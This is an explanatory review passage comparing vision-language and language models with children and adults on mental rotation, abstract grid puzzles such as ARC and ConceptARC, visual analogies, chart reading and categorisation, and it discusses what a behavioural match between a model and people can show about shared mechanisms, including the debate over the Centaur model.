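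The vision encoder may still contain the information needed for the task. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal vectors of ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, layer by layer, on block figures like those of Shepard and Metzler, text and realistic objects. Intermediate layers did better than final ones, and difficulty rose with the complexity of the rotation, as people's response times do. If a VLM's language model receives only the output of a late layer, it may miss the most helpful information. However, the language model may not use what the encoder captures, as with the overlapping circles that Rahmanzadehgervi's group tested.

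Mental rotation remains difficult for more recent models. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) reports scores on 90-degree rotations from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. A score of 3.5% would be far below chance on a two-option task like LEVANTE's, so the format must differ and the scores aren't comparable. The Claude model ranked first in rotation and third in counting, while a Qwen model ranked first in counting and seventh of eight in rotation. These rankings don't fit well with the idea that one missing ability, such as serial processing, explains the failures in both tasks.

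### Prompts, pixels and token limits

Several practical choices affect how childlike a model looks, and the prompt probably matters most. Asking the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to reason step by step raised its mathematics score from 30% to 57% but lowered its vocabulary score from 72% to 48%. Telling InternVL models that they were experts at matrix puzzles raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter version by 13 points and lowered that of the 2-billion-parameter version by 20.

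Tan and colleagues chose one minimal prompt for all models because its worst results were better than those of the other prompts. This is fair to the models, but if rewording the prompt can nearly double a small model's mathematics score, it can also change which children the model resembles.

Image size may matter too. The researchers scaled every image to 512 by 512 pixels, so if the 3×3 grid of a matrix puzzle fills one image, each cell is only about 170 pixels across. They also capped output at 1,024 tokens for open models and 2,048 for commercial ones, with reasoning switched on where a model offered it. In the preliminary study, some of the smallest models reached the cap before giving an answer. Strong models could also reach it on hard puzzles, since GPT-5.5 used more than 1,000 tokens just to count letters in the most crowded images of Wick's study. A low score on matrix reasoning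 might therefore partly reflect the cap.

The data from children also have weaknesses. Xiao (2026), in *When Your Ruler Is Wrong*, reports that when LEVANTE launched, its 342 mathematics questions shared only 23 difficulty values, so the test treated many questions as equally hard when they were not. This distorts a child's score, because a wrong answer counts too heavily if the question was harder than the system assumed. It also makes the computer choose questions poorly matched to the child.

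LEVANTE has since recalculated the scores of 2,657 children with better difficulty values. In matrix reasoning, the correlation between score and age rose from 0.37 to 0.50, which suggests the new scores are more accurate. In mental rotation, scores changed by nearly two units on average. Under the Rasch formula, a two-unit increase raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.88, and it would move a child up two of the ability bands that Tan and colleagues use. Recalculation can't change which questions a child received, but Xiao found in simulations that the error from question selection was smaller than the error from scoring.

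Language also complicates the comparison, because the main results come from English prompts while two-thirds of the children live in Colombia. A picture may match a common word in one language and a rare word in another, so a vocabulary item's difficulty may differ between languages. In Spanish and German, the models were about as accurate as in English on most tasks, but many did worse on vocabulary. LEVANTE's items are also available online, so some models may have been trained on them.

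### Model size and age

Model size is not equivalent to age, although larger models and older children both do better. A model with 1 billion parameters is not an earlier stage of one with 38 billion, since both have finished training, often on much the same material. The comparison between small models and less able children nevertheless relies on something like that equivalence. A child's development is closer to one model's progress during training, which Wang and Varma followed in their ResNet-50. Tan and colleagues could not do the same because, as far as they know, no prominent family of VLMs has released versions saved during training. They also did not have access to a VLM that writes answers and had learned from children's own experience.

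Frank and colleagues plan for every LEVANTE site to test each child at least three times. The data will show the order in which individual children acquire skills, as well as how younger children differ from older ones.

Other researchers have started to train models on data closer to what children experience. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a compact model from scratch and tested it on ten tasks adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of measures for very young children. The model did better than GPT-4o on some of the tasks.

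Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two kinds of VLM, one like CLIP and one like LLaVA, on 863 hours of video from head cameras worn by children aged 6 to 30 months. Both performed near chance on a test of words and grammar, even though the researchers drew its vocabulary from the models' own training data. The same designs performed almost as well as the original CLIP when trained on a similar amount of carefully captioned photographs.

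The difference is how closely the words match the pictures. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may talk about going to the park while the camera points at a shoe. Lin and colleagues measured the match by using CLIP to score how similar each utterance was to the image at that moment, then shuffling the pairs and scoring them again. They compared the two sets of scores with a symmetric variant of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ranges from 0, when shuffling makes no difference, to 1. The divergence was 0.92 for captioned photographs, 0.19 for instructional videos and 0.01 for the children's recordings.

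Children still learn to speak from this kind of input, so a model that needs tidy captions probably learns differently from them, even if it does well on a vocabulary test. Lin's group has set up a public competition on this problem, in which entrants may train their models only on the 863 hours of head-camera video.

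## Abstract visual puzzles and the rules behind the answers

Two solvers can reach the same correct answer by different routes. The comparisons described so far miss this because they use only which items each solver gets right and which wrong options it picks. Asking solvers to state the rule they used adds information about their routes, even when a model makes too few errors to compare.

### A puzzle that two rules can solve

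In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the source of the coloured-grid puzzles in de Varda's study. An answer counts only if every cell of the new grid is right. ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues released in 2023, is a similar but easier set of 480 problems, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Both resemble the matrix reasoning task, where Tan and colleagues found that most models did poorly.

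In one ConceptARC puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Researchers usually give such grids to models as text, with a digit for each colour, so that 2 stands for red and 5 for grey. Claude Sonnet 4 solved this puzzle with a rule about the digits: take the ones that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. These invented strips show how such a rule can work:

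| Strip | Digits | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Example 2 | 3 3 7 3 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Test A | 1 4 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Test B | 6 1 4 | 1 | 4 |

Both rules fit the two examples and give the same answer on test A, but they give different answers on test B, where the digits are out of order. Someone looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of the second rule, because colours have no obvious numerical order.

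### How the researchers graded the rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave ConceptARC to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, presenting the puzzles once as digits and once as images. The models had to state a rule in words with each answer grid. The human data came from Moskvichev's study, in which participants saw images, built their answers in an editor and wrote down their rules. That study kept rules only for correct answers.

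The team sorted the rules by hand into three classes. A "correct-intended" rule fits the examples using the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, a "correct-unintended" rule fits them in some other way, and an "incorrect" rule does not fit them.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. A human participant and Claude Sonnet 4 both described this rule, so their answers were classed as correct-intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid, so it was classed as correct-unintended. o3 proposed removing every shape of the smallest size, which did not fit all the examples.

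Grading the rules takes judgement, but the graders were fairly consistent. When four of them independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed on 85% of them on average, with a κ (agreement beyond chance) of 0.70. The models were less consistent. When each model did 48 problems three times, its rules fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of the problems, so one stated rule is weak evidence of how a model generally solves a puzzle.

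### Accuracy and rules compared with people's

The table gives results for models that could run Python code. The last column combines the rules behind correct and incorrect answers.

| Solver and format | Correct answers | Intended rule, correct answers only | Intended rule, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 46.0% |
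| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 23.5% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | at least 54% |

The 74.0% figure for people is too low because the team could not classify 19% of their rules. Of the rules it could classify, 91% were intended.

When given the puzzles as text, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct answers. People did so for about 7% of theirs, or 9% if unclassifiable rules are excluded. o3 also scored 21 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4, although the two stated the intended rule equally often. About half of that gap comes from correct answers for which o3 stated other rules, and the rest comes from o3 applying the intended rule more reliably.

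Unintended rules also produce correct answers less often on new grids. Based on the published shares, o3's grid was right 96% of the time when its rule was the intended one and 55% of the time when its rule was correct but unintended.

The models did far worse when the puzzles were given as images, and o3 without Python scored only 5.6%. Yet all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Even when o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was right only about half the time. The models often got the size of the grid wrong or put objects slightly out of place. Beger's group concludes that accuracy overstates the models' grasp of the concepts when the puzzles are given as text and understates it when they are given as images.

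The image format allows the closest comparison with people, who also saw images. Nobody has given people the grids of digits, so we don't know whether they would also find numerical shortcuts. The human accuracy of 73% counts only the first attempt. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4, and the higher human figure probably allows for repeated attempts.

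People and models found different concepts hard. Across the 16 concepts, o3's accuracy with text correlates with people's at −0.12. Most of the mismatch comes from the "clean up" puzzles, which were the easiest for people (89%) and the hardest for o3 (47%). Without them the correlation is 0.28. In these puzzles the solver has to remove stray marks and reproduce everything else, so a single error makes the answer wrong. The mismatch may reflect the difficulty of copying large grids more than the difficulty of the concept.

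Beger's group also tested directly whether a model depends on the digits by replacing each one with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, which leaves the logic of every puzzle unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the digits. The experiment cannot rule out that symbols are also harder for a model to read as a grid.

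### What changed, how it changed and how to apply it

A stated rule shows whether a solver found the right idea, but not which step led to a wrong answer. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits a visual analogy into three steps. A solver sees a familiar object before and after a change, such as one toy becoming two, and is first asked what kind of thing changed, such as colour or number. Solvers who get that right are then asked how it changed, for example that one object was added. Finally, all solvers see a new object and pick which of three pictures shows it after the same change.

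The benchmark has 1,400 changes in colour, size, number, rotation and reflection. Yiu and colleagues tested 42 children aged three to five, 250 adults, and four models: GPT-o1, GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. Adults were nearly perfect at every step. Children did well above chance at describing the changes and could apply them to new objects.

The models were good at the first step, and three of them beat the children at recognising changes of colour and rotation. They were worse at saying how the object had changed and worse still at applying the change. Even when told the correct rule, they still had trouble applying it for number, rotation and reflection, so finding the rule was only part of their difficulty. They also often chose different pictures when the same question was repeated.

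The strongest model, GPT-o1, resembled people in one respect. It made more errors in the last step where children made more errors and adults took longer to respond. It did well on colour and size but badly on number and reflection.

Newer models still struggle with analogies that involve several steps. In *VisAnalog* (2026), a model sees how one photograph changes into another and must answer a question about how a third would look after the same change. On one-step changes, o3 scored 77% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%. On four-step changes, both scored about 30%, while people scored 90%. The human figures are rough estimates from a small sample.

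KiVA is no longer hard for a system built for it. *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025) reports that the second-placed entry in a 2025 competition on the benchmark reached 95.9% accuracy. The entry is a vision network designed for these analogies, so its score is little evidence of whether a general-purpose model reasons as a child does.

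### Predicting single answers

*11Plus-Bench* (2025) tests whether the difficulty of a puzzle predicts who will solve it. Its 915 spatial puzzles, which include paper folding and finding hidden shapes, come from tests for children aged 11 and over. Three experts counted the parts in each pattern and the reasoning steps each puzzle requires. Fourteen models took the test, and three people answered 402 of the puzzles, scoring 72%, 87% and 85%.

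On puzzles with more reasoning steps, people took longer and models wrote more tokens. Steps involving spatial relations added to people's response time but barely predicted how much the models wrote, while complicated patterns in the question made models write more. People were also slower on the puzzles they tended to get wrong (a correlation of −0.28 between time and accuracy). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, response length had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02).

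The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from the same features whether a given answer would be correct. They report that people's success is highly predictable, while predictions of the models' success are close to random. The first claim is too strong. On the main measure, the weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, the classifier reached 0.63, 0.82 and 0.80 for the three people. But always predicting "correct" would score about 0.60, 0.81 and 0.78, because these people were usually right.

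A measure less sensitive to this is the probability that the classifier rates a puzzle the person solved above one the person missed. It ranged from 0.58 to 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so people's success was somewhat predictable. The classifier could not show the same for most of the models.

The models' unpredictability may mostly reflect low accuracy. Every open model scored about as well as random guessing, which would produce successes with no pattern. But the models did better on puzzles that more of the three people solved, which would not happen if their successes were random. Part of their difficulty was visual, since the GPT models scored 4 points lower on average when the question and all the options appeared in one picture, as they did for people, than when each was a separate image.

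### Whether a stated rule shows the process

Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's stated rule matched the grid it produced, correct or not, and found that it did in more than 90% of cases in both formats. This match doesn't show that the rules produced the grids, because a model could choose a grid first and then describe it. Research on reasoning traces also found that written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer.

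People's stated rules have a similar weakness, and asking for them can change how people solve the puzzles. When Yiu's group removed the questions about what changed and how, adults were as accurate as before but slower, and children became less accurate. Putting the change into words seems to have helped them. A study that asks for rules may therefore measure a slightly different way of thinking from one that asks only for answers.

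The wording of the rules is even weaker evidence. People more often used words such as "shape" and "line", while the models more often used "cell", "row" and "value". This may be because people think in objects and models in grid positions, or because people saw coloured shapes and the models read digits.

A better test is whether a solver can use the rule in other ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, five further tasks for each of 400 public ARC puzzles. The models had to:

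- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a pair that breaks the rule
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The three proprietary models scored 84% to 89% on the ordinary task. The five models passed all five further tasks on 21% to 58% of puzzles. Some of that drop comes from requiring a pass on every task, because a model that passed each one 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. That less easily explains why the models often contradicted their own rule even after writing a correct program for it. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. No group of ordinary participants has taken the five tasks, so it is unclear how far people's scores would drop.

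In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test of consistency. They generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, each with ten test grids. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved all ten grids in 23% of the puzzles and at least one in 93%. If it had either found each rule and always applied it or missed it completely, both figures would have been about 63%. It may have found partial rules that worked for some grids, or found the full rule and made mistakes in applying it.

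Mondorf and colleagues also measured how often two puzzles that share a label lie closer together in the model's internal space than two that don't, which would happen half the time by chance. The figure peaked at 73% for puzzles that share an operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. In the same layer, it was 64.5% for puzzles that share one of ConceptARC's concepts. The model seems to group puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the concepts the designers had in mind. The researchers did not test whether the model relies on these groupings when it answers, and there is no comparable measurement for people.

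### Current scores on ARC-AGI

ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, has two successors, and models have improved on both very quickly. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same type, and a human panel solved all of them. Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* that the best language model on its own, GPT-5-Pro, scored 18.3% on the public puzzles. The 2025 competition winner scored 24% on the private test. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the December 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

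ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goals. When ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In October 2026 EconoTimes reported that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that uses the provider's own software features. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with such an adapter.

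Much of the difference depends on what the software lets a model remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. A researcher using such a model as a cognitive model has to decide which setup corresponds to a person playing the game.

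These scores show that AI systems can now find rules that work on unfamiliar puzzles, but not that people use the same rules, because the scoring accepts any rule that produces the right grid. The competition entries can also adapt to each puzzle as they solve it, and a system that tries many candidate rules until one fits the examples may end up with a rule no person would consider. The rule study covers only models from 2025. A stronger model might state the intended rules far more often, and grading its rules in the same way would show whether it does.

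The ARC-AGI-3 games allow a similar check, because the organisers can read a model's reasoning alongside every move. When they did this for 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a common failure was to notice correctly what a single action did but build a false theory of the whole game around it. Nobody has yet published the same analysis of GPT-6 Astra's winning runs, so it is unclear whether it understood the games or won some of them with a false theory.

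## What a behavioural match can and cannot show

The VLMs in these studies match people only in part, but a later one might do much better. Suppose a VLM solved the same chart questions as people, chose the same wrong options on the others, and wrote more reasoning on the questions that take people longest. Many cognitive scientists would still deny that it explained how people read charts. Their argument has three premises:

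1. An explanation of behaviour has to describe the process that produces it.
2. Different processes can produce the same behaviour.
3. Matching behaviour is the only evidence that the model's process resembles the human one.

If all three are true, even a perfect match leaves the human process unknown.

### Same behaviour, different processes

Visual search gives a simple example of two different processes that produce the same behaviour. Suppose a person needs time t to check one letter and has to confirm that a display of n letters contains no T. A serial process checks the letters one after another, so the response time is n × t. A parallel process checks all the letters at once but divides a fixed capacity among them. Each letter then takes n times as long, so the response time is also n × t.

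Shah and colleagues explain this using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of description. The computational level is the problem a system solves, here deciding whether a T is present. The algorithmic level is the method, such as checking the letters in turn. The implementational level is the physical machinery, such as neurons or computer chips. A behavioural match is fairly good evidence that a VLM and a person solve the same problem, but much weaker evidence that they use the same method. Shah and colleagues cite Guest and Martin (2023) for the conclusion that similar outputs can come from different internal computations.

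Serre and Pavlick (2025) point out in *From Prediction to Understanding* that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions accurately from a false theory, in which the planets moved on small circles, called epicycles, that travelled around larger ones. They also describe a recent parallel in which researchers trained AI models on simulated orbits generated from Newton's laws. The models predicted the orbits well but failed on related physics problems. They had apparently learned the shapes of the paths without the law behind them.

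The comparison with Ptolemy does not hold for most VLMs in one respect. Astronomers adjusted the epicycles to fit the observations, so a good fit was unsurprising. A close match between GPT-4V's mistakes in reading charts and people's would need some explanation, because nobody adjusted the model to reproduce those mistakes. The model and people might share a method. The model could also be imitating the many human explanations and errors in its training text, without reasoning as people do.

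The premise that an explanation must describe a process is also open to dispute. Networks trained only to name objects came to resemble the visual cortex, which suggested that the demands of the task shape that part of the brain. This explanation is about the problem rather than the steps used to solve it, so it could be true even if the network and the brain took different steps.

### Narrowing the alternatives

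How much a match says about method depends on how easily a different method would have produced it. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that the model shares people's method by

P(match | same method) / P(match | different method)

Suppose we start with a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that a model and people use the same method. Their average accuracy might be similar 90% of the time if they do and 60% of the time if they don't, so finding similar accuracy raises the odds to 0.375, or a probability of 27%. Suppose the model also shows five effects that rival theories disagree about, each of which would appear 90% of the time with the same method and 50% of the time with a different one. These five results alone multiply the original odds by 1.8⁵, or about 19, which raises the probability to 83%. The calculation assumes that the five results are independent, which is optimistic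 because a method that imitates one effect may well imitate the others.

In the search example, displays that contain a T provide such a contrast. The serial process finds the T after checking (n + 1)/2 letters on average, while the parallel process with equal shares always needs the full n × t. However, a parallel process can also reproduce the serial pattern if its letters finish at random moments and the freed capacity passes to the remaining letters. Adding contrasts rules out more methods, but it never narrows them down to exactly one.

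Oude Maatman argues in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it* that psychology has this problem in general. Its data often fit several rival theories, and when a prediction fails, an auxiliary assumption may be wrong instead of the theory. Writing the theory as a formal model solves neither problem. In comparisons with VLMs, the linking hypothesis is an auxiliary assumption. A poor match between reasoning tokens and response time might mean that the model works differently from people, or only that tokens are a bad measure of its effort.

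One remedy is to test a single model on many tasks. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), replying to a critique by Bowers and colleagues of neural networks as models of vision, see the networks as a chance for psychology to have a general modelling framework that covers many phenomena and can still address single ones. A theory of one illusion can rely on assumptions that would fail elsewhere, but a model that has to read charts, count and rotate shapes can rely on fewer of them. However, a very large network also has enormous freedom to solve each task in its own way.

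When researchers have access to a model's internals, behaviour is not their only evidence about how it works. Serre and Pavlick describe several successes of interpretability, the study of what a network's parts compute. Language models represent grammatical categories internally, and those representations affect their output. Adding one direction to a model's internal vectors changes its response to "good" into "bad", and adding another changes it into the Spanish "bueno". The same directions work in many contexts. This suggests the hypothesis that relations between meanings might appear in people as similar regular shifts in patterns of brain activity, which neuroscientists could test even if the mechanisms in models and people turned out to differ.

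Shah and colleagues are more cautious, because layers and attention heads do not correspond neatly to psychological concepts such as working memory. Many of the most accurate VLMs are commercial products whose internals outside researchers can't inspect, so those researchers can seldom test whether the models that perform best on these tasks share a mechanism with people.

None of this justifies assuming that the mechanism must be different. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object to critics who dismiss language models as "just" predictors of the next word without specifying which capacity the models lack. Engineers trained the models to predict words, but that doesn't tell us what method the models learned for doing it.

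### Four stages, applied to an invented chart task

Shah and colleagues propose a procedure for getting from a match towards an explanation. It has four stages:

1. Adapt the task so that people and the model do functionally the same thing.
2. State the linking hypothesis.
3. Compare the model with people, giving most weight to the conditions that separate rival theories.
4. Repeat the comparison with other models and with altered versions of the same model.

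Stages 1 to 3 form an inner loop that tests whether one model reproduces human performance. Stage 4 is an outer loop meant to identify which features of the model the match depends on. Shah and colleagues write that without Stage 4, a match in a single model proves at most that such a match is possible.

In an invented task, people see two stacked bars side by side, with a dot on one segment of each, and judge which marked segment is longer. One theory is that people judge the length of each segment and compare them, so only the difference in length should affect how hard the task is. Another is that they compare the positions of the segments' ends, which should be harder when the segments start at different heights. The experiment therefore varies both the difference in length and the starting heights.

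At stage 1, the model should get the same pictures and the same two options as people. A written list of heights would turn the task into subtraction and remove the reason the starting heights might matter. Resolution also needs checking, because if the model shrinks the picture so that a segment is 80 pixels long, a 5% difference in length is only four pixels.

In Stage 2, the researcher could link the share of runs in which the model picks the right segment to the share of people who do. The researcher could also use the probability the model gives to the correct option. They should record both choices before seeing the results.

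At stage 3, suppose the results are these:

| Difference in length | Starting heights | People correct | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | same | 95% | 92% | 75% |
| 20% | different | 89% | 92% | 65% |
| 5% | same | 71% | 68% | 65% |
| 5% | different | 65% | 68% | 55% |

Model A averages 80%, exactly like people, and its accuracy correlates with theirs at 0.97. Model B averages 65% and correlates at 0.86. By either measure model A is the better match. But different starting heights cost people 6 points and model B 10 points, and make no difference to model A. Model A behaves as the length theory predicts, and people don't. It fails on the one comparison that the experiment was built to make. (With 1,600 human judgements per condition, each percentage has a standard error of about one point, so a 6-point effect would be reliable.)

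In stage 4, the researcher asks why model B shows the effect. They might train a second copy whose encoder loses exact vertical positions. If different starting heights no longer hurt performance but the difference in length still matters, the effect in model B depends on how it encodes position. The researcher should also test a short program that compares the ends of the segments with some random error. If it predicts people's performance equally well, model B has added little. Finally, if model B does better when the segments' tops line up but their bottoms don't, the researcher could test whether new participants do too. A successful prediction would be much better evidence than the original fit, though a method nobody has thought of could still explain the results.

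Most of the comparisons with people described so far include several models but do not vary one feature at a time. For example, the eight networks tested on the geometry puzzles differed in several ways.

### What a VLM could be used for

How serious the gap between match and mechanism is depends on what someone wants the VLM to do.

| Role of the VLM | What it is meant to show | Does it have to work as people do? |
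|---|---|---|
| Candidate mechanism | how people solve the task | yes |
| Proof that learning is enough | an ability can come from experience alone | no, but it should learn from the kind of input people get |
| Predictor | what people will do | no |
| Source of measurements | a quantity that another theory needs | no |

The argument from equal behaviour mainly weakens the case for using a VLM as a candidate mechanism. One success can prove that learning is enough, as when a network trained on photographs solves some geometry puzzles without built-in geometry, even if its method is quite unlike a child's. A VLM used for prediction or measurement needs only to be accurate, including on tasks and people outside the data used to check it.

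### Similarity judgements as measurements

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used VLMs to measure how similar people find different rocks. Many theories of categorisation need such measurements. One is the generalized context model, which Robert Nosofsky, a co-author of the 2025 study, published in 1986. It assumes that people store the examples they have seen and classify a new object by its similarity to them, so it needs a map on which similar objects lie close together to make predictions.

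Drawing the map is laborious because someone has to rate every pair of objects. The 360 photographs, 12 of each of 30 kinds of rock, make 64,620 pairs, and most pairs had only one or two human ratings. Sanders and colleagues asked several VLMs to rate every pair from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar). They then used multidimensional scaling to turn each set of ratings into a map with eight dimensions, in which the distances between objects follow the order of the ratings as closely as possible.

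The generalized context model converts the distance d between two objects into a similarity, e^(−cd), where c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It adds up the new object's similarities to all stored examples of a category J to get a total, S_J. The probability of choosing J out of M categories is

P(J) = (1 − ε) × S_J^γ / Σ S_K^γ + ε / M

The sum runs over all the categories. The parameter γ sets how strongly people favour the most similar category, and ε is the share of answers that are guesses.

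Suppose two categories, granite and basalt, have two stored rocks each. A new rock lies at distances 1 and 2 from the granites and 2 and 3 from the basalts. With c = 1, the totals are 0.37 + 0.14 = 0.50 for granite and 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19 for basalt (after rounding). If nobody guesses, people should call the rock granite 73% of the time when γ = 1 and 88% of the time when γ = 2.

The researchers fitted the three parameters to data from an earlier experiment in which people learned to sort 120 igneous rocks into ten categories. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices the theory explained with each map, both alone and combined with ratings of five other properties of the rocks.

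| Source of the map | Map alone | Map and five further properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| People's ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

GPT-4o's ratings thus predicted people's choices better than people's own ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the VLM supplies a "denoised" version of human perception, without the fatigue and the disagreements between raters. That is plausible given how few ratings each pair had. One could test this by collecting many more human ratings for a subset of the rocks and checking whether the human map then predicts choices as well as GPT-4o's does.

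Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o recognises some of the rocks and rates two granites as alike partly because both are granite. The participants whose choices the theory had to predict had just learned those geological categories, so a map that already contained them would have an advantage. The advantage of GPT-4o's map over the human one also shrinks to 0.7 points once the theory includes the five further properties.

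Once rotated to line up with the human map, GPT-4o's map correlated with it at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for red versus green. Allowing the map ten dimensions raised the colour correlation to 0.80, so the colour information was present but spread over more dimensions. Sanders and colleagues say that agreement between maps does not identify a mechanism. The theory of how people categorise is still the one from 1986, and the VLM only supplies ratings that a panel of people would otherwise give.

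### Centaur as a predictor

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to predict human behaviour with a language model. It takes only text, but the debate about it applies equally to any VLM trained on people's answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started from Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in words, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The training adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, and its only objective was to predict what each participant did next.

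Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without Centaur's extra training 0.58, and specialised cognitive models 0.56. These scores correspond to a typical probability for the actual choice of about 64% for Centaur and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in experiments outside its training data, such as a familiar task with a new story about magic carpets (0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model).

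*Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Psych-101 is a valuable resource but argues that Centaur has not faced severe tests of the effects that matter to psychological theory and that it lacks basic human limits. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reports critics' examples, such as Centaur recalling far too many digits and reacting faster than any person could. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. Binz and colleagues have some evidence against this last point. In a game where participants had to predict either people or an artificial agent with matched statistics, Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about the agent.

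*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) traces the dispute to functionalism, the view that a system is cognitive because of what it does, not what it is made of. It argues that Centaur's developers rely on functionalism without defending it, and that testing outputs alone cannot distinguish a cognitive system from one that only imitates cognition. This objection concerns whether Centaur is a model of the mind, not its use as a predictor.

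### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

Other critics question whether Centaur predicts people well enough even for practical use. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a participant's next choice from generating a series of human-like choices. Suppose a person picks option 1 on the first 55 trials and option 2 on the last 45, after noticing that option 2 has started to pay better. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule generated the choices itself, starting with option 1, it would never switch to option 2.

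Centaur played three tasks by itself. In the first, which was like the example, the better option changed halfway. Centaur adapted only weakly, and some simulated participants never switched. Llama without the extra training looked more human-like, although it was worse at forecasting. The comparison was with a simple learning model, not real people, which weakens this result. In the second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not. In the third, a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur kept using old rules far more often than people do.

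Binz and colleagues had also simulated the exploration task and reported a good match with people. They compared total reward and an estimated preference for uncertain options, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the better option was chosen with one or six choices left. A simulation can match people on the first two measures but not on the third, which is why Shah and colleagues put most weight on diagnostic contrasts.

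### Whether Centaur uses the task

Another criticism is that Centaur mostly ignores the experiment and extrapolates from the participant's earlier choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur still beat specialised models when the task description was missing. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks Centaur had predicted best and deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions and with the false order, and on two of the four with only the choices. Its predictions got significantly worse under all three changes, so it was using some of the missing information.

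The false order to press J every time is a doubtful test of whether a system can follow instructions. The text after the order recorded a person who was plainly not obeying it, so a system trained to predict that person's next choice could be expected to ignore the order either way.

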